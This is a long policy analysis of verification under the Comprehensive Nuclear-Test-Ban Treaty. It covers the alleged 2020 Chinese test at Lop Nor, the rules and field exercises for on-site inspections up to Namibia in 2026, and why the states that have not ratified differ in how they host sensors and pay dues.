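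The reviewed bulletin lists one event in the region that day, at 10:38 GMT, with a magnitude of 3.87. Kitov considers it too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. It is apparently the earthquake that the US Geological Survey measured at 4.1 and that *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, places about 200 kilometers from the site. CSIS also found no sign in satellite images of a test on that day.

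Other images show tunnels, boreholes, roads and explosives storage under construction at Lop Nor in recent years. This construction makes a testing program more plausible, but Russia and the United States have also been building at their old test sites, and permitted experiments need some of the same facilities. The American government may have better evidence that it keeps secret to protect its sources. A small Chinese test in June 2020 is possible, but the public evidence does not prove it.

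#### What an inspection could have added

If the treaty had been in force in 2020, the United States could have asked China for an explanation and then requested an inspection. Inspectors who arrived within weeks could have looked for aftershocks, radioactive gas and a fresh cavity. But there was a serious risk that they would search the wrong place, and then finding nothing would have left doubts. The two positions that Floyd gave are too far apart to fit into one inspection area, and the test site is in a third place. To choose where to look, the United States would have needed intelligence about a particular tunnel or borehole, and it would have had to show enough of that intelligence to win 30 votes on the Executive Council.

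It is also unclear whether anyone would have requested an inspection in time. Lori Dengler, who wrote about the case for the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, notes that Yeaw attributed the finding to more recent analysis of the signal, and guesses that AI helped bring the event back to attention. If analysts recognized the event only years later, the short-lived gases were long gone by then. Inspectors could still drill to look for a cavity and long-lived radioactive material, if they knew where to drill.

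If the treaty had been in force, an inspection could have tested the accusation, though it might not have settled it. The United States would have had to support its request with evidence, and China could not lawfully have refused an approved inspection. At present, the United States can withhold its evidence and China can keep its site closed. Neither country has ratified the treaty, so both are helping to keep the inspection procedure from becoming available.

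### How small an explosion the ban covers

The treaty bans "any" nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States applies what it calls a zero-yield standard, which forbids any experiment that produces a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction (one that keeps growing), however little energy it releases. SWP counts 34 permitted subcritical experiments by the United States since 1992 and estimates that such a test releases nuclear energy equivalent to about 0.1 milligrams of TNT.

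Governments have disagreed more about whether others follow the treaty than about its text. In May 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not observing its nuclear testing moratorium in line with the zero-yield standard. The Group of Eminent Persons, a panel that promotes the treaty, replied that all signatories share the zero-yield understanding of Article I (CTBTO (2019)). In October 2026, Daryl Kimball said much the same about the five recognized nuclear powers in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

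In a 2009 report by a congressional commission on nuclear strategy, American opponents of ratification argued that the treaty had no agreed definition of what it banned, and that Russia and perhaps China were interpreting it more loosely than the United States. The negotiating history counts against a loose reading, since France and the United States gave up their proposed exemptions for small explosions in 1995. But without a written definition, a government would have some room to use its own.

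Seismic stations cannot settle this argument. In a hydronuclear experiment, a conventional explosive compresses nuclear material just enough to start a brief supercritical reaction. Most of the force may come from the conventional explosive, so from a distance the experiment looks like a legal subcritical one. According to Liang, such tests can still be useful for safety and for some simple weapon designs.

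Even treaty inspectors might struggle to tell the two kinds of experiment apart, because they would arrive afterward and both kinds leave nuclear material underground, perhaps in a sealed steel vessel. Radiation detectors beside the experiment while it took place would work better, but they would require cooperation in advance. In 2005 the Arms Control Association and other groups proposed confidence-building measures at test sites, but some governments called the idea premature. In 2023 the head of the American nuclear weapons agency suggested letting other countries monitor subcritical experiments. SWP reports that the Biden administration also invited observers from the other four recognized nuclear powers to the Nevada site, and that Russia and China declined.

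### Nuclear testing and site visits in 2026

According to United24 Media, the Washington Post reported on 9 March 2026 that American intelligence agencies believed China had carried out a series of very small nuclear tests at Lop Nor in recent years. The United States has also accused Russia of very small tests. Kimball noted in October that nobody had independently confirmed either accusation.

No country had openly resumed nuclear explosions by then. Days after Trump's announcement in 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the planned American tests, and Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) identified them from his description as subcritical. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives and released radioactive tracers in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to detect muffled tests (The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability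 to detect nuclear* (2026)). Such experiments could help analysts interpret weak signals, but China has little reason to trust American analysis of a Chinese event.

The two governments have also been talking privately. Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report on the talks from September. American officials pressed China about the alleged tests, and China denied them. According to Govorit Moskva's *WSJ*, a Russian summary of the same report, the talks were about reducing risks and new ways to verify, not about an arms control agreement.

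In October CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed visiting each other's nuclear facilities, including American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. China had raised the idea first, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik reported that the United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites. Arranged visits would be much weaker than inspections, since the host could choose what to show. But they would let foreigners into sensitive places before the test ban entered into force. China was reportedly considering them while still refusing any talks that might limit its nuclear buildup.

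## On-site inspections: the rules and the exercises

An on-site inspection under the CTBT, unlike an arranged visit, would start with an accusation and follow deadlines that the accused state could not change. Article IV of the treaty sets out the main steps (Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 1996). The treaty's Protocol, which is part of the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), contains the detailed rules.

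The invented case used in the CTBTO's first full exercise, held in Kazakhstan in 2008, helps explain the rules. As Johnson (2008) describes it, seismic stations recorded underground shocks in Arcania, an imaginary Central Asian republic that had openly carried out more than 20 nuclear tests during the Cold War. Arcania said the cause was a shallow earthquake about 20 kilometers from where the data center had placed the event. Its neighbor Fiducia did not believe this and requested an inspection.

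### Asking before inspecting

Fiducia could first use the treaty's consultation and clarification procedure. It could question Arcania directly, and it could ask the Director-General, who heads the treaty organization, for any relevant information the staff held. It could also send its question through the Executive Council, which would have 24 hours to pass it on. Arcania would then have 48 hours to answer, and the Council another 24 hours to forward the answer. If Fiducia found the answer inadequate, it could ask again and then call for a Council meeting.

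Fiducia's inspection request would have to report the results of this consultation or explain why there had been none. Fiducia might have a good reason to skip it, because a single round through the Council can take four days, and in that time about 40 percent of the xenon-133 from a test would decay.

### The first four days

The request must give the estimated place, depth and time of the event, with margins of error, and a map of the proposed inspection area. Arcania's earthquake was only 20 kilometers from the location the data center had estimated, so one area could cover both.

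Fiducia must also hand over all the data it bases the request on, whether from the monitoring network or from its own national technical means.

Fiducia sends its request to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. The Director-General must acknowledge it within two hours and pass it to Arcania within six. Within 24 hours the Director-General must also check that the request is complete and send it to all the other parties.

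The Director-General also immediately asks Arcania for an explanation, which Arcania has 72 hours to give. The Council has to vote within 96 hours of receiving the request. If the question reached Arcania six hours into that period and Arcania took the full 72 hours to answer, the Council would have only 18 hours to consider the answer. Fiducia could still withdraw the request if the answer satisfied it.

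### Why an abstention counts against a request

An inspection needs at least 30 yes votes from the 51 members of the Council, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no. If 29 members voted to inspect Arcania, two voted against and 20 abstained, the request would fail. Arcania could avoid inspection if just 22 members did not vote yes, and a government that does not want to defend a suspected violator in public may well be willing to abstain.

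Fiducia might also have fewer than 51 possible votes, though it would still need 30. Article IV lets the requesting state and the accused state join the Council's discussion "without voting". It does not specify whether they lose their votes if they are members of the Council. If they do, and both are members, Fiducia would need 30 votes from the other 49. A party that owes at least two full years of dues also has no vote, unless the Conference of the States Parties makes an exception.

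The treaty divides the seats among six regions. Africa has ten, and North America and Western Europe share ten. Latin America and the Caribbean share nine, and Southeast Asia, the Pacific and the Far East share eight. Eastern Europe has seven, and the Middle East and South Asia share seven. A request backed by every member from North America and Western Europe would still need 20 votes from other regions.

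Later decisions follow different rules, and in one of them abstentions help the inspectors.

| Decision | Votes required | Effect of an abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Start the inspection | 30 in favor | Makes an inspection less likely |
| Continue after the team's first report | None; it continues unless 26 vote to stop it | Helps the inspection continue |
| Drill | 26 in favor | Makes drilling less likely |
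| Extend the inspection beyond 60 days | 26 in favor | Makes an extension less likely |
| End early, if the team recommends it | None; it ends unless 34 vote to keep going | Helps the inspection end |

If the Council rejects a request because it is frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations and can suspend that state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. These penalties address the fear of abuse that Israel and others raised in the negotiations, but they might also discourage a state from making a sincere request when its evidence is weak.

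### The team arrives

The team must reach Arcania within six days of the request. If the Council took all four days to vote, only two would be left, so the organization's staff have to start preparing before they know the result. Arcania would get at least 24 hours' notice.

The team can have at most 40 members in the country at once, except during drilling, and none may be a national of Fiducia or Arcania. If all 40 divided the largest permitted area equally, each would cover 25 square kilometers. Fiducia may send an observer. Arcania can refuse to admit the observer, but the refusal goes into the inspection report.

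Every party can object in advance to individuals on the organization's list of inspectors. Once Arcania has received notice of an inspection, it cannot have anyone removed from the team. It may check at the border that the organization has approved the equipment, but it must get the team to the inspection area within 36 hours of the team's arrival in the country. Work there must start within 72 hours of that arrival and no later than nine days after the request.

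### From binoculars to a drill

The Protocol lists the permitted techniques and says when the team may begin using each of them.

| Technique | What the inspectors look for | When they may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Position finding | The exact boundaries of the area and the coordinates of places in it | From the start |
| Observation, photographs and video, including infrared | Craters, disturbed ground, recent digging, equipment | From the start |
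| Gamma radiation measurements | Unusual radioactivity at or near the surface | From the start |
| Samples of soil, water and air | Radioactive particles and gases from a nuclear explosion | From the start |
| Passive seismic monitoring | Aftershocks, which can show where to search | From the start |
| Active seismic surveys and resonance seismometry | Cavities and zones of broken rock | After the first report, if the inspection continues |
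| Ground-penetrating radar and magnetic, gravity and electrical measurements | Buried objects, cables and cavities | After the first report, if the inspection continues |
| Drilling | Radioactive samples from deep underground | After a separate vote |

The team has the right to fly over the area for up to 12 hours in total, and should do so as soon as practical. On this first overflight, it may bring only binoculars, passive location-finding equipment, and still and video cameras. Flying with infrared cameras, gamma detectors or magnetic sensors requires Arcania's consent. This is a serious restriction because an aircraft with a gamma detector can survey a large area much faster than people on the ground.

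The most urgent job is to look for radioactive gas. Physics Today's *The search for an underground nuclear test* calls argon-37, xenon-131m and xenon-133 the smoking guns of a nuclear test. Splitting atoms produces the two forms of xenon, and the explosion also releases neutrons that turn some of the calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37. Xenon-133 has a half-life of about five days, xenon-131m about 12 days and argon-37 about 35 days.

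Suppose Fiducia filed its request a week after a nuclear explosion and each step took as long as the rules allow. The inspectors would start work on day 16, when about 12 percent of the xenon-133 would be left. By the time their first report was due, on day 36, less than 1 percent of the xenon-133 would remain, but about half the argon-37 would. At the end of the normal inspection period, on day 71, about a quarter of the argon-37 would be left. These figures do not account for the time the gas needs to rise through cracks in the rock. If that takes several weeks, the inspectors might find nothing at first and have to sample the same place again.

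The order of techniques reflects this. From the start, inspectors can take samples and record aftershocks, which also die away, while the search for a cavity can wait.

The first report is due within 25 days of the Council's approval. The Council can stop the inspection within the next 72 hours. If it does not, the inspectors may use the other techniques except drilling, which requires a separate vote. An inspection can last up to 60 days from approval, and the Council can add up to 70 more if the team considers this essential.

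### What the inspected state may hide

The Protocol's managed-access rules let Arcania protect secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection. Arcania can cover equipment, or limit a radiation measurement to showing whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present. It can also examine the team's photographs and keep any that show sensitive sites unrelated to the inspection.

Inspectors may not enter buildings until the inspection has continued past the first report, except to walk through one to a mine or tunnel that has no other way in. After that point, they have to convince Arcania that they need to enter a particular building and cannot do the work from outside. The two sides then negotiate how many inspectors may go in and what they may do there.

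Arcania may also declare restricted-access sites of up to four square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total, which is 5 percent of the largest permitted inspection area. The sites must be at least 20 meters apart, and inspectors may put instruments up to the boundary and look at any open ground inside. The center of the largest permitted circular site is about 1.1 kilometers from the edge, so seismometers around it could still pick up aftershocks from underneath. Gas might be harder to find, because it could come up through a crack in the middle. A few inspectors may enter for specific tasks if they can show that they need to.

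The Protocol gives the inspected state "the right to make the final decision regarding any access", subject to its obligations. If Arcania refuses access, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in another way, but the team cannot force entry. The team's report must describe how much access and cooperation it received, so a refusal that kept the inspectors from learning what happened would at least be on record.

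Arcania has 48 hours to comment on the draft report. The organization attaches these comments to the report, and inspectors who disagree with each other may add their own observations. The inspectors report facts, and the Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and whether the request for an inspection was abusive. The Conference can suspend a violator's rights under the treaty or recommend collective measures consistent with international law. It can also take the case to the United Nations, and the Council can do so if the matter is urgent.

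### Kazakhstan and Jordan

The CTBTO has held three full exercises, called Integrated Field Exercises. The month-long Arcania exercise took place at the former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, as AP's *Exercise aims for system to detect nuclear blasts* reported in 2008.

The second exercise took place beside the Dead Sea in Jordan in November 2014. According to The Independent, it covered 1,000 square kilometers of desert, the most the treaty would allow, and was the largest the organization had held. About 40 scientists and technicians acted as inspectors, while other participants played the inspected state and tried to mislead them (*Scientists get set for simulated nuclear inspection* (2014)).

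The organizers in Jordan planted boreholes and underground cables for the inspectors to find, and hid containers of radioactive argon and xenon. They could not make a real explosion cavity, so they prepared false instrument data that would indicate one. To keep the evidence consistent, they also had to assume a depth for the explosion and an amount of radioactive material that had escaped.

John Walker, who led the evaluation team, gave a preliminary verdict in Inter Press Service's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). He said the exercise had been successful "on its own terms" and had clearly improved on the one in Kazakhstan and on three smaller exercises in the two years before it. He was judging whether the exercise had met its objectives, which is easier to establish than whether the team would catch a real violator.

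*On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, a poster about the third exercise by Summers and Bramnik of the CTBTO's inspection staff, lists what each exercise covered. The table gives some of their assessments. The last column shows what the organization expected to have available, which may differ from what the inspectors used.

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Available for Namibia, 2026 |
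|---|---|---|---|
| Aftershock monitoring | Full, with 30 stations | Full, with 50 stations | Full, with data sent from the field |
| Gamma radiation measurements | Limited | Full | Full |
| Radioactive xenon measurements | None | Full or partial | Full |
| Argon-37 measurements | Demonstration only | Full or partial | Laboratory analysis away from the site |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Full | Full |
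| Active seismic surveys | None | Partial | Full |
| Resonance seismometry | None | None | Partial, without data processing |
| Drilling | None | None | Concept only |

In Kazakhstan, the borrowed radiation detectors did not meet the specifications that member states had set, and nobody measured xenon, which is one of the best ways to show that an explosion was nuclear. The exercise in Jordan filled most of these gaps, though it relied on member states' support for several techniques, including the gas measurements.

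Argon-37 would be the most useful gas if inspectors arrived late, but the organization was still developing a way to measure it in the field. Under the Protocol, inspectors may send samples to outside laboratories only if they can show that they cannot do the analysis on site, and at least two laboratories must analyze the samples. Argon-37 decays slowly enough to allow this, but the team might have to wait for the results before deciding where to search next.

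### Namibia, 2026

Sri Lanka was originally due to host the third exercise. New Era's *Floyd reappointed as CTBTO executive secretary* still named it as the location when Floyd set out priorities for a second term. After that plan fell through, Namibia offered to host, which the CTBTO (2025) confirmed in November 2025. The exercise began almost twelve years after the one in Jordan.

The exercise in Namibia ran from 10 October to 20 November 2026 in the Erongo Region, on the Atlantic coast. The inspectors arrived through Walvis Bay and were based in Swakopmund. According to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), the organizers brought in about 150 metric tons of equipment by sea and air. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reported that the teams were searching about 900 square kilometers for planted sites. The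 N$150 million in the headline is about US$8 million to $10 million, at 15 to 19 Namibian dollars to the US dollar, or roughly 6 or 7 percent of the Commission's annual budget.

In the provisional staffing plan, about a third of the 250 or so participants came from the CTBTO's secretariat and a quarter from North America and Western Europe. African countries supplied 10 percent, and Latin America and the Caribbean 5 percent. Only a minority could serve as inspectors, because of the limit of 40. A separate group of experts from member states wrote the scenario.

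Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026) describes an exercise area of desert, rocky ground and dry riverbeds that includes the Rössing uranium mine. Some of the soil is naturally rich in uranium, which is a realistic difficulty because inspectors have to distinguish suspicious radioactivity from the local background. But the organizers used artificial data and no nuclear material, so the exercise was less demanding for the gas detectors than the one in Jordan, where there was real radioactive gas to find.

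No public evaluation seems to have appeared by early December 2026, two weeks after the exercise ended. That is not surprising, because the organization and its members planned to spend a year analyzing the lessons of the exercise in Jordan. The evaluators will probably judge the new exercise partly by its published aims, which include testing whether the organization has kept its existing skills, showing what it has developed since 2015 and finding what still needs work.

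Four young researchers from Egypt, Kazakhstan, Italy and Russia had already compared the first two exercises in a paper for the CTBTO Youth Group (2026). Their recommendations for Namibia included better logistics, better data integration and more regional training, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

### How ready a dormant system is

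The organization has most of the instruments it needs for on-site inspections, and hundreds of people have practiced an inspection under something close to the treaty's rules. People often call the inspection system dormant, which suggests that it is complete but inactive, and that is largely true of the equipment and training.

Several other parts of the inspection system are not final yet. The Protocol leaves many procedures to an operational manual, which the Preparatory Commission drafts but only the Conference of the States Parties can approve. The Conference cannot meet until the treaty is in force, so experts can test and revise the manual but it remains a draft. The list of approved equipment is also a draft for the same reason. Inspectors therefore train under rules that governments could still change.

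There are no official inspectors either, which is why Xinhua calls those in Namibia "surrogate inspectors". States have 30 days after entry into force to nominate candidates, and the organization has 60 days from the same date to send out the first list. Each party then has 30 days to object to people on it, so the list might not be final until about three months after entry into force, though the treaty requires the verification system to be ready on the first day. States could do much of this work informally in the 180 days between the last required ratification and entry into force.

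Drilling is the largest technical gap. No exercise has included it, and the organization had only a drilling concept for Namibia. If the gases had decayed and no radioactive material had reached the surface, drilling might be the only way to prove that an explosion was nuclear.

None of these gaps is as important as the lack of a legal right to inspect before the treaty enters into force.

### What a willing host cannot show

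The exercises can show whether inspectors can use their instruments, share data and work together in difficult terrain. They can also test inspectors against some forms of obstruction, because participants playing the inspected state can argue about access and try to mislead the team. The organizers know what they have hidden, so they can check whether the inspectors find it. Nobody could check the result of a real inspection this way, so a team that found nothing would not know whether there was anything to find.

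Speed is harder to test with a willing host. Preparations in Namibia took more than a year and included advance visits, training for local experts and a communications test. The organization arranged accommodation, vehicles and aircraft before the inspectors came. It would have six days to prepare for a real inspection, too little time to send heavy equipment by sea to a distant country. An uncooperative government could also cause small delays that would be hard to prove deliberate, for example by questioning the paperwork for a detector.

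The organizers also have to make sure that participants practice everything on the program. Summers and Bramnik write that these exercises need prepared interventions, or "injects", to "expedite, disturb or otherwise steer activities". This is sensible in a training exercise that lasts a few weeks. But if the organizers give a new clue to inspectors who are looking in the wrong place, the exercise cannot show how often a real team would have missed the right place.

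The participants who play the inspected state have no real weapons secrets to protect and will not face sanctions if the inspectors find the planted evidence. A government that had secretly tested a weapon could put a restricted-access site over the place where gas was most likely to escape, refuse flights with gamma detectors and spend days negotiating over each building. All of this could look like legitimate use of its rights under managed access.

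A guilty state could also refuse to let the team in. That would break the treaty and probably convince many governments that the state had something to hide, but the team could not search the site. The exercises could not test how likely a refusal is, because Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia had agreed to host them. None of the three has nuclear weapons or is among the nine holdouts.

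## How the states that have not ratified treat sensors and inspections

Five of the nine holdouts host certified monitoring facilities, but none has hosted a full inspection exercise. This seems to fit the idea that states accept sensors because sensors intrude so little, but that is probably not the main reason. If it were, all nine should be willing to host sensors, and their objections to the treaty should have something to do with inspectors.

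| Holdout | Certified facilities | Sends data | Dues for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 | Yes | Paid in part |
| Russia | 32 | Yes, with a gap in 2019 | Paid in full |
| China | At least 6 | Yes, since about 2014, with gaps | Paid in full |
| Israel | 3 | Yes | Paid in full |
| Iran | 1 | Reportedly stopped in 2007 | No payment listed |
| Egypt | None by 2021 | No certified station to send it | Paid in full |
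| India, Pakistan, North Korea | None | No | Not members, so they owe nothing |

The last column shows payments up to 31 December, from the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2025). By 23 August 2026, Egypt and Israel had paid in full for 2026 too, but China and Iran had not, according to the CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026). China may just pay late in the year.

Dues go into a common budget that pays for both sensors and inspection preparations, so a government that pays in full helps train and equip inspectors, whether or not it wants them on its own territory. Among the states that have not ratified, only the United States seems to have ever refused to pay for inspection preparations.

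### The American Senate vote

President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in 1997. It needed a two-thirds majority, but on 13 October 1999 only 48 senators, including four Republicans, voted for it, while 51 voted against and one voted "present".

Senators who opposed the treaty had two main technical objections. They doubted that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and they thought other countries could conduct small tests without being detected. Some also complained that the Executive Council's 30-vote rule would let other governments block an inspection that the United States wanted. They seem to have worried much less about foreign inspectors on American soil than about the treaty's verification being too weak.

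The verification argument's effect on the result is hard to judge. The treaty had waited two years in committee when the Republican leadership scheduled a vote at about two weeks' notice, and 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone it. Senators voted nearly along party lines. Some opponents thought the United States should keep the option of testing, and better monitoring could not have changed their minds.

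The monitoring network was more popular than the treaty. In November 1999 a British minister said that the Clinton administration still wanted Congress to pay the full American share of the budget. The minister mentioned reports that the treaty's opponents might try to cut this funding, but added that the same reports noted widespread support for a global monitoring system (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 10 November 1999 vol 606 c164WA*, 1999).

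### Two reports from the National Academies

After the vote, the US National Academy of Sciences examined the technical objections. Its 2002 report concluded that a complete network could detect and identify explosions of about 100 tons in hard rock across most of the Northern Hemisphere, if the tester did nothing to hide them. It judged that no tester could be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. It also found that the United States could keep its existing weapons safe and reliable without testing if it paid for the necessary scientific work.

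The 2012 report, which also examined muffled explosions, found that both monitoring and the care of American warheads had improved in the meantime. According to the report, an on-site inspection would probably find evidence of any explosion above about 100 tons if inspectors knew fairly precisely where to look and the inspected state did not obstruct them.

Neither report led to another vote. President Obama promised in April 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but put the effort into a nuclear arms treaty with Russia instead. The Congressional Research Service (2012) noted that the administration wanted to start a public education campaign about the test ban treaty, and that the Senate had held no hearings on it in that Congress or the one before.

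The reports rebutted the claim that a country could secretly carry out large tests. They did not guarantee that very small tests would be detected, so a senator who insisted on verification down to zero yield could still vote no.

### Paying for sensors but not inspections

President George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not withdraw the American signature. On 21 August 2001 Pierce Corden, an American representative to the Preparatory Commission, announced in Vienna that the United States would keep paying for the International Monitoring System but would no longer fund or take part in other activities, notably those related to on-site inspections.

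The sum involved was small. Bleek's *White House to Partially Fund Test Ban Implementing Body* cites a State Department estimate that work unrelated to the monitoring system took up almost 4.5 percent of the Commission's budget, or about $900,000 of the $20 million the United States owed for 2002. The policy was apparently a compromise between officials who thought the government should pay nothing toward a treaty it did not intend to ratify and others who saw value in both the monitoring and the inspections.

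The 2003 budget request followed the same policy, with $18.2 million for monitoring and nothing for inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Bush Requests Funds for CTBT Monitoring* explains that the administration refused to fund inspection work because it had decided not to seek the treaty's entry into force. The administration still considered the sensors useful for detecting tests.

This apparent preference for sensors over inspections, the clearest among the holdouts, probably came from opposition to the treaty's entry into force rather than from an objection to inspections. The United States had wanted stronger inspections than almost anyone else in the negotiations, and there is no sign that it later came to find them too intrusive. But inspections could not start until the treaty entered into force, so a government that opposed entry into force had little reason to prepare for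 them, whereas the sensors were already producing data.

Other governments were unhappy with the American decision. Russia's foreign ministry said it was widely seen as incompatible with a signatory's obligations. One foreign official suspected that the Americans "wanted to show that they are not 100 percent on board" while keeping the benefits of monitoring. The Commission was reviewing whether states that had signed but not ratified should keep their access to the data. They kept it, so the ratifying states gave up one way to pressure the holdouts.

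American support for the sensors was also unreliable. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States had fallen so far behind on its dues that it had lost its vote in the Commission, though it still received the data. The Commission also could not employ Americans until the United States paid. Some intelligence officials wanted to settle the debt, partly because the Commission could build stations in China and Iran, where the United States had no access. The administration requested $18 million for the following year, which the Arms Control Association calculated was still about $3 million too little.

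The policy on inspections changed under President Obama. American experts returned to the Commission's inspection work, and the United States contributed people and equipment to the 2014 exercise in Jordan. In September 2009, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton led the American delegation to the conference on entry into force. Fox News described this as a return after ten years. TheMilSource's *The CTBT is in danger* (2019) describes the exclusion of inspection work as a Bush-era policy and puts the American share of the budget at 22.47 percent. It is less clear when American dues began to cover inspection work in full again.

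In 2016 Senator Marco Rubio and other members of Congress went further and threatened to deny money to the monitoring system, on the grounds that the United States had better sensors of its own. The Stimson Center called this half true, because American sensors were better but also secret, so they rarely helped in a public dispute about whether a country had cheated.

A later bill proposed restricting American funding for the Commission. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Support for the CTBTO Enhances U.S. and Global Security* objected that many of the Commission's staff support the monitoring stations directly or indirectly, so cuts to its other work could still harm the sensors. It also warned that other countries might respond by withholding money or data.

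### American policy in 2025 and 2026

In late 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a UN resolution supporting the treaty. It explained that it could not support calls for ratification and entry into force because it was not pursuing ratification (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026, *Key Issues for the 2026 NPT Review Conference*). President Trump had announced a return to nuclear testing weeks before the vote (IPS, 2025, *US Stands Alone Defying UN Vote on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). But Kimball (2025) writes in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the directors of the American weapons laboratories do not think explosive tests are necessary to keep the arsenal reliable.

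The US administration still supports the sensors. In October 2026, a new station in Antarctica completed the American part of the network. The government also paid some of its 2025 dues. If its share was still 22.47 percent, it owed about $31 million. All members together left roughly $22 million unpaid, so the United States must have paid at least about $9 million.

The network has also been useful to the administration. When the State Department, by then led by Rubio, accused China of a secret test in February 2026, it cited a recording from the network's station at Makanchi, Kazakhstan. The department may have had better data from secret American sensors, but it could show other governments the Makanchi recording without revealing what those sensors can do.

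### China

China has said for more than twenty years that it supports the treaty and that its legislature is considering ratification. Many outside analysts think it is waiting for the United States to ratify. China fought hard in the negotiations to restrict inspections, but it does not publicly cite inspections as its reason for not ratifying.

China was also slow to take part in the sensor network. Its stations started sending data to Vienna only around the beginning of 2014, more than 17 years after China signed the treaty. The Commission certified the first one, a radionuclide station, in December 2016. Two seismic stations and two more radionuclide stations followed in 2017, and an infrasound station in 2025 (CTBTO). China's certified stations often had trouble sending data during 2019.

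The stations were no more intrusive in 2000 than in 2017, so intrusiveness cannot explain why China changed its mind when it did. North Korea's nuclear tests may have contributed. They took place close to the Chinese border, and the stations that opened in 2017 filled a gap in the network's coverage of the region.

China could also decide how fast to proceed. It could build a station without sending data, send data without completing certification, and interrupt the data later. The fixed deadlines of an inspection would not allow this. Sensors reveal little, but a government might also find them easier to accept than inspections because it can stop cooperating at any time.

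### Russia

Russia ratified the treaty, including its inspection rules, in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. The inspection rules had not changed in that time. According to *Tried and tested* (Ajudeonu, Albalawi and colleagues, 2025), Russian officials said they wanted to restore "strategic parity" with the United States, which had never ratified.

Russia's withdrawal of its ratification made little difference to the monitoring. Russia is still a signatory and has kept its national laws for implementing the treaty (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira). It still hosts its monitoring stations, and it sent experts to the inspection exercise in Namibia. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, has said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first (Good Morning America).

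Russia's case counts against the idea that states stay out of the treaty because they dislike inspections. But its earlier ratification is not strong evidence that it would have welcomed inspectors, because the US Senate had already rejected the treaty and Russia knew that nobody was likely to ask for an inspection soon.

### Israel, Egypt and Iran

Israel best fits the theory about intrusiveness. It hosts two seismic stations and a laboratory and pays its dues, but it is openly worried about inspections, as it was during the negotiations. Israeli officials want the inspection system to be ready and protected against abuse before Israel ratifies.

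Before ratifying, Israel also wants equal standing in the treaty's decision-making bodies, where it belongs to the same regional group as Iran and several Arab states, and it wants other countries in the region to join the treaty and comply with it. Its standing is connected to its concern about inspections, because how easily someone could abuse an inspection depends partly on who sits on the Executive Council. Weaker inspection rules might therefore not be enough to persuade Israel to ratify.

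Egypt has not ratified because it does not want to accept further nuclear restrictions while Israel remains outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. This objection is unrelated to inspections on Egypt's own territory. Egypt pays its dues, but in 2021 it was still only planning to have two monitoring stations certified.

When Iran signed the treaty, it complained that the text did too little for nuclear disarmament, gave too large a role to national intelligence, and put Israel in the Middle Eastern group. Iran has one certified station, a seismic one, which reportedly stopped sending data in 2007. International sanctions make it hard for Iran to send money abroad, so its unpaid dues may not be a political choice. But its seismic station is no more intrusive than other countries', and it could help Iran study its many earthquakes.

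### The three states that never signed

India, Pakistan and North Korea have no reporting stations. The treaty places a primary seismic station and an infrasound station in Pakistan, but neither is working. India was also expected to host stations, but it withdrew them from the planned network in June 1996, when it announced that it would not sign.

India and Pakistan both shared seismic data in the voluntary trials that scientists ran before the treaty, though they later refused to share it. A seismometer in the treaty's network is no more intrusive than one in those trials, but hosting it would mean helping to enforce a treaty that India considers discriminatory because it does not commit the nuclear powers to disarm. Pakistan has generally tied its decision to India's.

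Pakistan has attended the Commission's meetings as an observer since 1998, its scientists have taken part in training courses, and it has discussed building the two stations. This suggests that technical work can interest a government that has not signed the treaty, but after 28 years neither station is working.

India and Pakistan declared moratoria on testing in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2018, according to Mukhatzhanova and Alvira. All three could therefore host stations without giving up any tests they acknowledge planning. North Korea broke off relations with most international nuclear bodies long ago, and its six tests showed that the network can detect tests there without its help.

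### What best explains participation

The sensors are much the same in every country, so their low intrusiveness cannot explain why Russia hosts 32 facilities and India none. Low intrusiveness may still have been necessary for governments to accept the sensors, since few would have let foreign technicians search their weapons sites every month in return for earthquake data. But it was not enough to bring in India, Pakistan or North Korea, or to keep Iran's station sending data.

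The benefits explain more of the differences. The United States gets recordings from places that its own agencies cannot reach, and evidence it can show in public. China gets better coverage of North Korea. But India and Pakistan would also benefit from earthquake data and from monitoring each other, and that has not persuaded either of them. Signatories get the data whether or not they host a station, so access to the data alone gives a government no reason to accept one.

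Testing moratoria made it easier for the nuclear powers to participate in the monitoring network, because a government that has stopped testing loses little by hosting a seismometer. But the three states that never signed the treaty also have moratoria. A moratorium is easier to end than a treaty commitment, so a government may stay out of the network to keep its options open.

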